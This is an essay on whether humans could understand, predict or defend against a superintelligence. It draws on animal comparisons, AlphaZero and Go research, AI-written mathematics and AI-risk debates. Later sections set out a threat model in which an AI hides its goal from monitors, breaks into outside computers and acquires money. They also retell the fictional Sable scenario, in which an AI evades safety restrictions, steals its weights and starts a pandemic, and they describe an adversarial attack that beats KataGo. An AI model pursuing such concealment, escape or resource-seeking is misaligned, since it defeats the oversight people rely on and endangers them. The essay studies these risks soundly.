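Ants had no part in making people. Humans are building AI systems, and that gives them at least three advantages that ants never had.

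Unlike ants and dogs, humans choose what kind of mind to build. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that an AI's goals come from its makers. This helps only as far as training produces the goals the makers intended, and, as parents know, making a mind tells you little about what it will want. Humans may also gradually lose this advantage if machines design their own successors.

Developers train language models on enormous quantities of human writing, so these systems start out with human concepts and can put their answers into human words. Humans did not get their concepts from ants. Chilson and Schwitzgebel nevertheless consider AI stranger than an octopus, because an octopus has a body and looks for food and mates. They seem to underrate the effect of the writing, which lets an AI discuss human subjects, such as mortgages, that an octopus cannot. But a machine could also learn concepts from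 its own experiments that might have no human equivalent.

Developers can study an AI system in ways that ants cannot study humans. They can copy the system, run it twice from the same starting point with one word changed, and read every number it contains. Interpretability research tries to explain a system's behaviour from these internal workings, though having the numbers is a long way from understanding them.

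All three advantages concern the machine's origin, so they hold even if its intelligence far exceeds human level. They would not help with a machine whose owner kept it secret, or one that no longer let anybody inspect it.

### Being baffled and being beaten

People who use the comparison with ants also tend to mix up two fears, that humans would not understand a superintelligence and that they would lose to it. The first can happen without the second. In 1957 the United States government set out to eradicate the red fire ant, which had arrived from South America in the first half of the century. Over the next two decades officials had millions of hectares treated with poison, but the ants kept spreading even though they understood nothing about the campaign.

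The ants survived because they were numerous and bred quickly, and because people also cared about the wildlife that the poison was killing. Humans breed slowly and live in cities that depend on a few power lines and water mains, so they could not count on surviving in the same way. They also could not assume that a superintelligence would care about anything that an attack on them would damage.

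Chimpanzees understand humans far better than ants do, yet they are endangered, and Suddendorf thinks that humans have helped bring all the living apes close to extinction. Understanding protects someone only if it comes in time and they can act on it. A chess novice may see that his opponent will checkmate him in two moves and have no way to stop it.

### Which inferences the comparison supports

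People draw many conclusions from the comparison with animals, and it supports some of them much better than others.

| Inference | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A creature can live alongside a mind and have no idea what that mind is doing | Supported | Ants and dogs do so every day |
| Failing to notice any limit to one's understanding is no proof that there is none | Supported | A chimpanzee does not notice that it lacks physics |
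| Minds far more capable than human ones are possible | Weakly supported | Animal minds differ enormously, and nothing suggests that humans are at the top, but animals cannot show how much room there is above |
| Some of a superintelligence's reasons would be beyond any human | Weakly supported | Other species lack concepts that humans have, but humans have language, teaching and tools |
| Humans would understand nothing about a superintelligence | Not supported | An ant fails because it has no abstract thought, and humans have it |
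| Humans could predict nothing that a superintelligence would do | Not supported | Even a dog predicts some of what its owner will do |
| A superintelligence would treat humans as humans treat ants | Not supported | That depends on what it wants, and people also protect some animals |
| Humans would lose to a superintelligence because they could not understand it | Not supported | Fire ants survived a campaign they could not understand |
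| Humans would be safe if they understood a superintelligence fairly well | Not supported | Chimpanzees understand humans better than ants do and are endangered |

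## Evidence from AI systems that already outperform people

Humans are the more intelligent party in comparisons with animals, but machines have outperformed them at chess since 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and now also do so at Go and in parts of mathematics. These machines are much narrower than a superintelligence would be, but researchers can experiment on them.

David Manheim, who writes about AI risk, distinguishes fields where superhuman performance stays intelligible from fields where the best solutions might make no sense to any human, however long they studied them. A far better chess program still plays chess, and people who watch its games can mostly see what it is doing. A machine that designed cities would have to keep to plans that people understand, because residents have to find their way around. Manheim is unsure whether fields of the second kind exist.

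One reader replied that part of chess is already unintelligible. Programmers have computed perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces by starting from all the checkmates and working backward one move at a time. Their tables include wins that take 50 moves or more, and often nobody can say why a move is right except that the others turned out to be worse. Manheim answered that these tables come from exhaustive search, which takes no intelligence. A superintelligence could not search every possible virus or machine design, because the number of possibilities grows exponentially. It would need good hunches about where to look, so the question is whether people can learn them.

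The most famous such hunch is move 37 in the second game that DeepMind's AlphaGo program played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move astonished the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Manheim doesn't know whether the move was beyond human understanding or only a style that Go players have since learned.

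### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If people can learn to make a machine's intuitive judgements, it should be possible to teach them how. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network turns each position into thousands of numbers, and a search through possible continuations uses the network's evaluations to choose a move. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) had already identified many human chess concepts in the network, although it was trained without human games. Schut's group wanted to find concepts in AlphaZero that were new to people.

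They looked for them in four steps:

1. They picked positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. An idea that a program learns only late in its training is likely to be a complex one.
2. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that its search had rejected. They then looked for a weighted sum of the network's numbers, using as few of them as possible, that was higher all along the preferred line. Each such sum was a candidate concept.
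3. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the full program's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, to see whether it had learned anything general. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They kept only candidates that they could reconstruct better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

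About 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived. The third step also tests how well a weaker version of a program can learn to predict a stronger one. After 50 passes through a small set of well-chosen examples, the weaker version did as well on a concept as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated continuations, without explanation. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

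| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, though the fourth by only one puzzle. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance may have shifted the average) of 0.12, but their own counts imply at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts. With the larger standard error, the gain is still probably real, but much less certain.

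Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because the sample was so small. They also acknowledge that the later puzzles may have been easier, and that the players may have learned only to look for strange moves. They compared their AI students with others that had practised on random positions, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters, so nobody can tell how much of the grandmasters' gain came from the concepts.

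One puzzle illustrates what the players were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further, so that Black would push a pawn to attack it, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defences of Black's king, so a few moves later it was worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose.

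Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar to any grandmaster, but this grandmaster had not thought of combining them here. The puzzle shows a gap in human chess knowledge, which is a much smaller limitation than cognitive closure. The study was unlikely to find an idea that humans cannot grasp, because it kept only ideas that a weaker program could learn from a few examples. It shows that people can probably learn some of a superhuman program's ideas, but it does not measure what share they can learn.

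The scores also measure action prediction, because the players had to find the move AlphaZero would choose. Even after their lesson, some of the best players in the world got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The researchers chose difficult positions, so the players would presumably do better in ordinary ones.

### What Go players learned

Go players have been learning from AI for much longer, and in far greater numbers. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. An improved version of AlphaGo beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in 2017. Afterwards he said that no human had even "touched the edge of the truth of Go", according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*.

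The historical record suggests that he was too harsh. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes running a program similar to AlphaGo's successor on human games from the last 300 years. The later the game, the more often the program chose the same move as the human player. People had apparently been approaching the program's way of playing long before such programs existed, and they did so much faster after one became publicly available in 2017.

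*Computers and chess masters* reports that the quality of Go players' individual moves had been fairly stable until a strong free Go program came out in 2017, then rose by two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players improved more than older ones. Players in the Korean army, who had no access to the program, did not improve significantly, while players outside the army did. This is good evidence that the program caused the improvement.

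*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examines 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. Players' choice of the first two moves shifted sharply in 2018, but within a few years it was changing no faster than before AlphaGo. Beheim also compared the first 50 moves and found no new families of openings after superhuman AI arrived. A group of young professionals had changed openings far more in the early 1930s.

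Players now play better at every stage of the game, which suggests that many learned some of the reasons for the machine's moves. Copying the moves without understanding them would not take players far, because opponents soon leave the memorised lines and the player then has to know what the moves were for. But the machines remain far ahead. Beheim gives a rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, the program that followed AlphaGo, and says that no human has ever been above 3,900. By the rating formula, a human 1,285 points behind would score about one point in 1,600 games.

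### How a weak player beat a top Go program

A player that loses to amateurs can beat a top Go program, even though ratings like these suggest it has no chance. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained one that beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in more than 97% of games. KataGo was playing at a strength well above any human's. Even when it examined 10 million possibilities for each move, it lost 72% of the time.

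The weak player, which the researchers call an adversary, learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. To plan ahead, it had to predict KataGo's replies, so the researchers let it run KataGo's network on the positions it was considering. The adversary learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group, and then to surround the ring. KataGo fails to defend the ring and loses all of it at once.

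Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without computer help. They could not predict most of KataGo's moves, but they could beat it because they knew an important weakness in how it played. The adversary program could predict KataGo's moves in far more detail, but only by querying KataGo itself.

This result shows that confidence that the stronger player will win, which is part of Vingean uncertainty, can be misplaced. Ratings come from games against opponents who play Go in the normal way, so they do not account for an opponent that has searched for one particular weakness. KataGo can therefore lose to the adversary even though it beats professionals, who beat amateurs, who beat the adversary.

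KataGo's developer tried to fix the problem by training it on positions with such rings, starting in December 2022. The new versions easily beat the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained fresh adversaries and tested this defence along with two others:

| Defence | What the new adversaries achieved |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on hand-made ring positions | One won 91% of games against the December 2023 version with a different trick; another won 56% against the May 2024 version with a larger ring, even when KataGo searched deeply |
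| Nine rounds in which program and adversary took turns to improve | One won 81% of games after training with less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the program |
| A network with a different internal design | Ring attacks still beat it |

The defences made the program harder to beat, especially when it had more time per move. But most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring, and Tseng and colleagues say humans can easily handle all of these. An amateur can learn the general idea of a ring in danger from a few examples, while KataGo seems to have learned only the particular rings it trained on.

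People should not expect to beat a superintelligence in this way. The adversary practised against a copy of its opponent that never learned from its defeats, and could lose any number of games while looking for a weakness. A superintelligence that kept losing to the same trick would probably notice, and people might not get a second attempt.

### Checking a proof and understanding it

Mathematics is a harder test than board games because mathematicians want to know whether a statement is true and why. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. Four days later, in *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted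 three withdrawn proofs and 14 that had needed repairs, which they consider normal for this kind of research.

They also found that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a computer language for writing proofs. A proof in Lean spells out every step, and a program checks that each one follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. The program can do this without understanding what the proof is about, much as the man in Searle's Chinese room follows his rule book without understanding Chinese, though the program is far more reliable.

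Even when Lean checks a proof flawlessly, people still have to make sure that the statement it proves is the one they intended. If a theorem's conditions are so strict that no number can meet them, Lean will accept a correct proof of it even though the theorem applies to nothing. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

People also have to check whether the Lean proof and the written paper contain the same argument. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen, of the University of Cambridge, found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem, and OpenAI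 says its models may have come up with two different proofs. A mathematician who reads the paper to learn why the result is true may therefore be studying a different argument from the one checked in Lean.

The clearest case of people checking an AI's work without fully understanding it came in November. OpenAI's model had produced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four known forces, is mathematically sound. This is one part of a famous two-part problem, and the other part remains open. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the proof runs to 1,147 pages of ordinary text and about a million lines of Lean. By 10 November, five physicists had checked the Lean version and were satisfied that it matched the problem, but they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written text.

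Many mathematicians have had similar trouble. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found that one of the October results, a special case of the Hodge conjecture, simplified his own work. In late November he still did not know whether anybody understood the proof, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by 72news.ru (2026). Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found a solution to one of his favourite problems in the collection, could not make sense of it, and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away.

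Readers may fail to understand a proof because it is badly written, because it is too long, or because it contains an idea they cannot grasp. Only the last would suggest a limit on human thought, and so far there is more evidence for the other two. The unreadable paper in the editor's story may well have been badly written, since OpenAI had people edit the text of one of its most important results to make it readable.

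Much of the difficulty in the Yang–Mills case comes from the proof's length. A physicist reading a page an hour, 40 hours a week, would need about 29 weeks to finish it. The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten Balabans could have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the proof required more human labour than anyone had put in, but not a new kind of thought.

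Experts who have had time to read AI results closely have sometimes found human ideas in them. Scientific American reports that specialists went through a paper of nearly 250 pages on earlier results by OpenAI's Astra model and concluded that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent mathematical publications without proper credit. Another example may be the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced in November that he had obtained the proof with the help of AI. Vedomosti (2026), also relaying the *Financial Times*, reports that the claim was still being assessed but that some members of the Lean community were fully confident in it. Kim's supervisor, Ana Caraiani, regards the proof as largely a victory for human mathematics because it rests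 on structures that people built.

These are a few cases out of hundreds, and mathematicians have had only weeks to study most of the proofs. Some may contain ideas that no one will be able to explain. The machine also works much faster than people. The October results took about 1,100 hours of computing, an average of three hours for each of the 372 groups, and many computers can share that work. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that experts typically need months or years to review one major result.

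Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests using what is known about how people understand computer programs to tell when a mathematician has understood a proof. He studied program comprehension in the 1980s by recording programmers as they thought aloud while maintaining software. Programs and proofs have much the same logical structure. A computer can run a program that nobody understands, but a programmer who has to change it needs to know what each part is for. Similarly, someone who understands a proof should be able to change the problem a little and say which steps will still work.

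The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians would find all sorts of new uses for the ideas in the October papers once they understood them. He adds that they could instead leave both the understanding and the applications to AI. That would produce more theorems, but people would be relying on the AI's ideas without understanding them.

### Looking inside the machine and reading its reasoning

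People who cannot follow a machine's output can try interpretability, the study of its internal workings. The grandmasters' puzzles came from work of this kind. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined another network that plays at grandmaster level, which processes a position in a series of layers. In the early layers, the researchers could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute most to the network's strength, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time if a concept were equally likely to be present or absent.

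Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". They may be right, but the numbers also have a more ordinary explanation. Once a network has used a fact about the centre to judge a position, it may not need to keep that fact in a form that researchers can detect.

In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, Schwartz (2022) argues that the part of a machine's success that people cannot explain will only grow. Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, gives the example of searching for top quarks, unstable particles that physicists identify from what they decay into. Neural networks do this much better than methods based on physicists' knowledge. Researchers can extract a few simple, understandable quantities from a network, but the network always does better than those quantities alone. Schwartz thinks the unexplained part is what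 makes the machine powerful, and that people should no more expect an explanation of it than a cat should expect to learn calculus.

The remainder matters to anyone who wants to be sure what a machine will do in every case. His forecast that the remainder will keep growing is less certain. It rests largely on comparing the number of parameters in language models with the number of synapses in animal brains, which is little evidence of whether people can understand either. The grandmasters' results also weaken the comparison with a cat, since no amount of practice would raise a cat's calculus score from 25% to 47%.

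Language models offer another kind of evidence, because they write out much of their reasoning in words. People can read this reasoning afterwards and try to work out why a model acted as it did. But it may leave out the real reason or give a false one, so they also have to compare it with what the model did. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor than before.

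### Why games and proofs are limited evidence

These cases bear on different senses of modelling a mind, and people did much better in some senses than in others.

| Case | Sense of modelling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters solving AlphaZero's puzzles | Predicting actions | 25% correct before the lesson, 47% after |
| Go ratings and the ring attack | Predicting outcomes | Reliable against ordinary opponents, wrong against the adversary |
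| Experts using the ring attack | Knowing its general nature | One known weakness was enough to win |
| Go players after 2017 | Following its reasons | Probably learned some of them, since their play improved |
| The Yang–Mills proof | Following its reasons | Five experts accepted the proof without fully understanding it |
| The adversary running KataGo's network | Simulating it | Possible for a machine with access to the network |

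These results may not apply directly to a superintelligence, because they come from fields where success can be checked automatically. The rules of chess and Go determine who has won, and Lean checks whether a formal proof is valid. Machines became superhuman in these fields partly because automatic checking lets them practise millions of times without human help. It also makes these machines unusually easy to study. Nobody has a comparable test of whether a new law will work or a stranger is trustworthy. Manheim gives the example of treatments for ageing, whose side effects might take decades to appear. A machine could propose a treatment that people couldn't judge either by following the machine's reasoning or by waiting for the result.

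AlphaZero also has no goals outside chess and nothing to gain from misleading a grandmaster. Researchers could choose which of its ideas to teach, repeat the lesson and look inside the network at any time. A superintelligence that wanted to keep its plans secret could make this much harder, and it would know about the experiments people had done on weaker systems.

The evidence could also understate how much people can learn from a more intelligent mind. AlphaZero cannot explain its play, so the grandmasters were given only sequences of moves and had to work out the ideas themselves. A commenter on Manheim's post suggested that chess endgames may look inscrutable only because no machine yet understands people well enough to write a good endgame textbook. A superintelligence would probably be a good teacher, so people might learn far more from it than the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero,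 provided that it wanted them to.

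## What follows for judging catastrophic risk

People draw opposite conclusions from the claim that nobody can know what a superintelligence would do. Some infer that humans could not plan a defence against one, because a defence has to anticipate the attack. Others infer that nobody can justify a forecast of catastrophe, because that too would require predicting what the superintelligence would do.

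Bostrom's 1998 comment on Vinge contains a warning for both groups. If people could know nothing about the world after the first superintelligence, they could not anticipate how their earlier actions would affect it and would have no reason to try to make it turn out well. A company that tested its system for ten years could then expect no better result than one that skipped the tests. Bostrom regretted that some writers had made unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity, because he thought this tended to create "a mental block".

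People know a good deal about a world without a superintelligence, so they could refuse to build one even if its behavior were totally unpredictable. But they would then have no grounds for preferring one way of building it to another. Anyone who recommends more testing or a different design assumes some knowledge of what those would change.

Many defences work without anyone predicting the attack, so being unable to predict it does not make defence impossible. A bank's vault door and time lock stop many plans that nobody at the bank has imagined, because they remove opportunities that those plans share. Such defences can still fail against a route that nobody thought to close, and the real world has many such routes, so defences are worth having even though no single one should be relied on. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists "technologies we haven’t yet concretely anticipated"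 among the dangers to prepare for, alongside bioweapons and drone swarms. Some preparation for unknown dangers is possible, since a hospital can keep spare beds for an epidemic without knowing which disease will cause it.

Being unable to predict what a far more intelligent mind would do does not show that it is safe, just as knowing nothing about a mushroom does not show that it is safe to eat. Complete ignorance would not even yield a probability, because the result depends on how the possible outcomes are divided. If "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" are given equal shares, the chance of catastrophe is a half, but splitting "no catastrophe" into "stagnation" and "prosperity" makes it a third. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) says that uncertainty counts against confidence on either side. He thinks Yudkowsky was premature in telling a newspaper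 columnist that he had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI, and that it is just as premature for sceptics to declare victory.

### One threat model, step by step

How much people need to know about an AI system depends on the danger they are assessing. Suppose a system acquires money, computers and equipment against its operators' wishes, and eventually uses them in a way that kills many people. To estimate how likely this is, people can ask whether judging each step requires knowing the system's goal, abilities, opportunities or exact plan.

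| Step | Goal | Abilities | Opportunities | Exact plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training gives the system a goal its makers did not intend | Only that it differs from theirs | No | No | No |
| 2. It tries to get more resources | Only that more resources would help | Enough to plan ahead | No | No |
| 3. It hides this from its operators | No | Compared with those of its monitors | What the monitors can see | No |
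| 4. It gains the use of outside computers | No | Skill at breaking into systems | How secure the systems are | No |
| 5. It gets money and human helpers | No | Skill at earning, persuading or stealing | Who will pay it or work for it | No |
| 6. It keeps its resources when people try to take them back | No | Compared with those of everyone opposing it | What it controls by then | Useful for blocking it |
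| 7. Many people die | Whether it has a reason to spare them | Whether it can do harm on that scale | Which weapons or infrastructure it can reach | Useful for blocking it |

The first step is the most disputed. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) defend it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by comparing AI training to evolution. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), natural selection favoured people who sought energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sucralose, a sweetener with no energy. Training an AI to win human approval might likewise produce one that would eventually drug people to make them look happy.

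Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize, reject the comparison between AI training and natural selection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue that natural selection can adjust only an animal's genes, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a network directly. They think training is more like the way a brain learns. For example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. Neither comparison settles what training does to an AI's goals, but researchers can study that in existing systems.

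If the system does have an unintended goal, the second step requires knowing very little else about the goal. More computers would help the system if its goal were to prove theorems or make paperclips, but not if its goal were a small task with a near deadline.

The third through sixth steps depend mostly on opportunity. AI Frontiers retells an episode from the book in which OpenAI's o1 model was asked to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems. The programmers had forgotten to start one of the servers, so o1 found an open port, started the server itself and completed the task. The episode shows that a system can use an opportunity its operators did not know they had left. It is not evidence that o1 had any other goal, because it was doing what its operators had asked. For the fifth step, AI Frontiers reports that a language model with an account on the social network X asked its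 audience for money to rent a server and now holds over $50 million in cryptocurrency.

Opportunities can also disappear. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI argues that by the time a superintelligence appears, many other AI systems will exist, people will have fixed the security errors, and no easy ways to make money will remain. A system might then fail at the fourth or fifth step even if an equally intelligent one would have succeeded earlier. Kraus adds that cheap language models could check everything a more capable system writes and remembers for signs of malice.

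The seventh step does not require the system to hate people. Most people bear orangutans no ill will, as the book points out, but they clear the forests where orangutans live because they want the land. An assessor has to know whether the system cares about people and whether anything it wants conflicts with what people need. Judging the danger does not require a list of the system's moves for any of the seven steps.

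### The demand for a route

Sceptics often ask exactly how a superintelligence would defeat humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their book's chapter "We'd Lose" by separating "hard calls", such as which strategy the machine would use, from "easy calls", such as who would win. They use the comparison with Stockfish both here and on their companion site, If Anyone Builds It. Kraus quotes another comparison from the book, in which a cavalry regiment from 1825 faces a modern army and the cavalrymen cannot describe the weapons that are about to kill them.

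Soares has conceded that a short version of this answer may not satisfy people. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said that very smart machines would rearrange the world for their own purposes and that people would die as a side effect, then added that this was perhaps "too abstract an answer". The book also discusses how this could happen. The questions it addresses, listed in the site's *Resources for Chapter 6*, include how an AI could threaten anyone from inside a computer.

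The chess comparison leaves out the starting position. Both players begin with the same pieces, but if Stockfish had only its king, it could not beat anyone, because a lone king cannot give checkmate. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* makes a similar point about the strategy game StarCraft. It accepts that a superintelligence would win easily from an equal start, but argues that a small change in the starting conditions would make winning impossible. The chess comparison therefore makes the outcome easy to predict only once someone has shown that the machine would start with enough resources to win.

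Some arguments that AI could defeat humanity don't assume powers that nobody can imagine. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even "merely human-level" systems could do so by quickly coming to rival humanity in numbers and resources. Copying a program is much faster than raising a child. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that humanity would lose to an AI that was smarter than any human, could do anything a human has ever done, could carry out long-term plans, and had no particular wish for people to live happily. The review bases this conclusion on the AI's abilities and goals, without describing how it would win. Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether anyone will build such a system and what it would want.

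Yudkowsky and Soares also describe one complete route to catastrophe, in a three-chapter story about an AI called Sable. In Kraus's account, Sable gets round its safety restrictions, steals its own weights (its parameters), runs a copy that nobody monitors, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then improves itself, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, and covers the Earth with power plants.

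Spelling out the route lets readers find its weak points. Kraus thinks the company could have noticed that Sable had begun reasoning in a language its makers could not read. Better security could have kept the weights and the laboratories out of reach. He also finds it implausible that a world with systems this capable would have no meaningful AI rules, and that a plague could last years without anyone suspecting an AI.

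Defeating Sable on paper does not defeat every other plan, though. Some made-up numbers show what is at stake. If a route has eight steps and each has an 80% chance of success, the whole route succeeds with probability

0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

A critic could reasonably call it unlikely. But if the system had ten such routes, and they succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one would work is

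1 − (1 − 0.17)¹⁰ ≈ 0.84

The routes are probably not independent, because many of them share a step. If all ten begin with the theft of the weights, and good security reduces the chance of that theft to 10%, their combined probability cannot exceed 10%. A critic who rebuts the Sable scenario still has to consider the other routes, and someone who replies that a superintelligence would always find another way has to explain why the same obstacle would not block them.

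### Whether anyone could refute the forecast

An unspecified route is also hard to refute, since critics have nothing to examine. Barnett and colleagues criticise the book's claims about motives on similar grounds. They say the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts how future superintelligences will behave but makes no testable predictions about earlier systems. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares count AI misbehaviour as a sign of "alien" drives but dismiss friendly behaviour as a display learned in training. They compare this to reasoning that a colleague who brings in home-made biscuits might be plotting to poison the office.

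A commenter on a repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected to the insistence that only empirical evidence counts. The commenter has a point, because a forecast that nobody can test in advance may still be true. For example, scientists can't stage a large nuclear war to see what it would do to harvests, so they test parts of the forecast, such as how long smoke stays in the upper atmosphere and how much light a crop needs.

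Researchers can do something similar with the steps of a threat model. They can test whether a system deceives its monitors or breaks into computers it has no permission to use, and they can give it a fair chance to do so. Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers. Those incidents are evidence about abilities and opportunities at the fourth step, but much weaker evidence about the seventh.

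How far such tests can be trusted depends on whether AI changes gradually. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a gap between the last system too weak to kill everyone and the first one able to. They think a method that works before the gap may fail after it, much as tests on Earth may not show how a spacecraft will perform near Mars. Barnett and colleagues expect a continuum instead. They think AI systems will spend time in a middle position like Microsoft's, hard to shut down but unable to take over the world, and that people can observe and correct problems during that time. Kraus also finds that the book does not make clear why there should be such a clean break. But even if ability increases gradually, tests could still mislead, because a system almost strong enough to win would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough.

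### How exactly people must know the goal

The threat model requires only rough knowledge of a system's goal, but making the system safe may require much more. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* argues that people must predict a system's goal more precisely as the system becomes more capable, because a slightly wrong goal leads a more capable system to do more damage.

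The argument draws on a mathematical result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. If a goal leaves out some of what people value, then under plausible assumptions pursuing it far enough makes things worse for them overall. A simple case shows how. Suppose a company tells an AI system to shorten its deliveries. Saving x minutes on each delivery is worth 10x to the company, but the extra accidents cost it x², so that

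net value = 10x − x²

A weak system that saves 4 minutes is worth 40 − 16 = 24. A strong system that saves 12 minutes is worth 120 − 144 = −24. Both have the same faulty goal, but the company would not have noticed the fault while using the weak system.

*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* also argues that a system's goal becomes harder to predict as the system gets smarter. A planning system chooses actions with a value function, which estimates how much future reward each situation will lead to. The estimate depends on the system's model of the world, and a smarter system has a better model than its observers do. This is a good reason to think that people could not reproduce the estimates, but a weaker reason to think that they could not know the goal, which is separate from the estimates. A strong chess program's evaluation of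 a position may surprise a grandmaster, but its goal is still checkmate, as it was when the program was weak.

The first argument is therefore the better one. It bears on several AI companies' plan to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Whether that works depends on whether the help AI can give grows faster than the precision safety requires, and the argument's proponents acknowledge that nobody knows. Kraus is somewhat more hopeful. He finds it hard to rule out that near-future systems will be both capable enough to contribute useful ideas and safe enough to use.

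### Humans who work for ants

Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would need instructions, and people might not know what to ask for. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and Oxford, expects such a machine to have options that no human could have thought of. Since no human can give an example of one, he imagines instead that ants have somehow made humans serve the ants' wishes, as ants would understand them, and he writes short fictional memoirs by those humans.

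In one memoir, the humans get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters near an ant colony, so they breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, drop them beside the colonies and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants first, which saddens the humans, but on average the arrangement suits them very well. People who write about AI often tell stories like this, in which a machine pursues a badly chosen goal to an absurd extreme. Conitzer adds that the ants could neither have foreseen the farms nor understood them afterwards; humans might likewise never know what had harmed them.

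The ants could try to prevent this by restricting what humans may do. In another memoir, the humans are allowed to study the world but can only give advice. They learn to tell the ants where food and predators are. When a deadly fungus arrives, the humans understand it but cannot explain infectious disease to an ant, and the ants are helpless. Conitzer sees the same limit in proposals for an AI that only answers questions.

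Another group of humans is allowed to act only in ways that ants can recognise. They can turn an infected ant away from its colony but cannot use an antifungal drug, because no ant could understand what they were doing. As a result, many colonies collapse.

In the last memoir, by a spaceship engineer, humans now try to work out what ants would want if they understood everything that humans do. After some controversy, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because ants able to understand the choice would no longer be ants as they are. If the Council instead maximised the ants' pleasure, it would be acting on its own idea of what is good for them.

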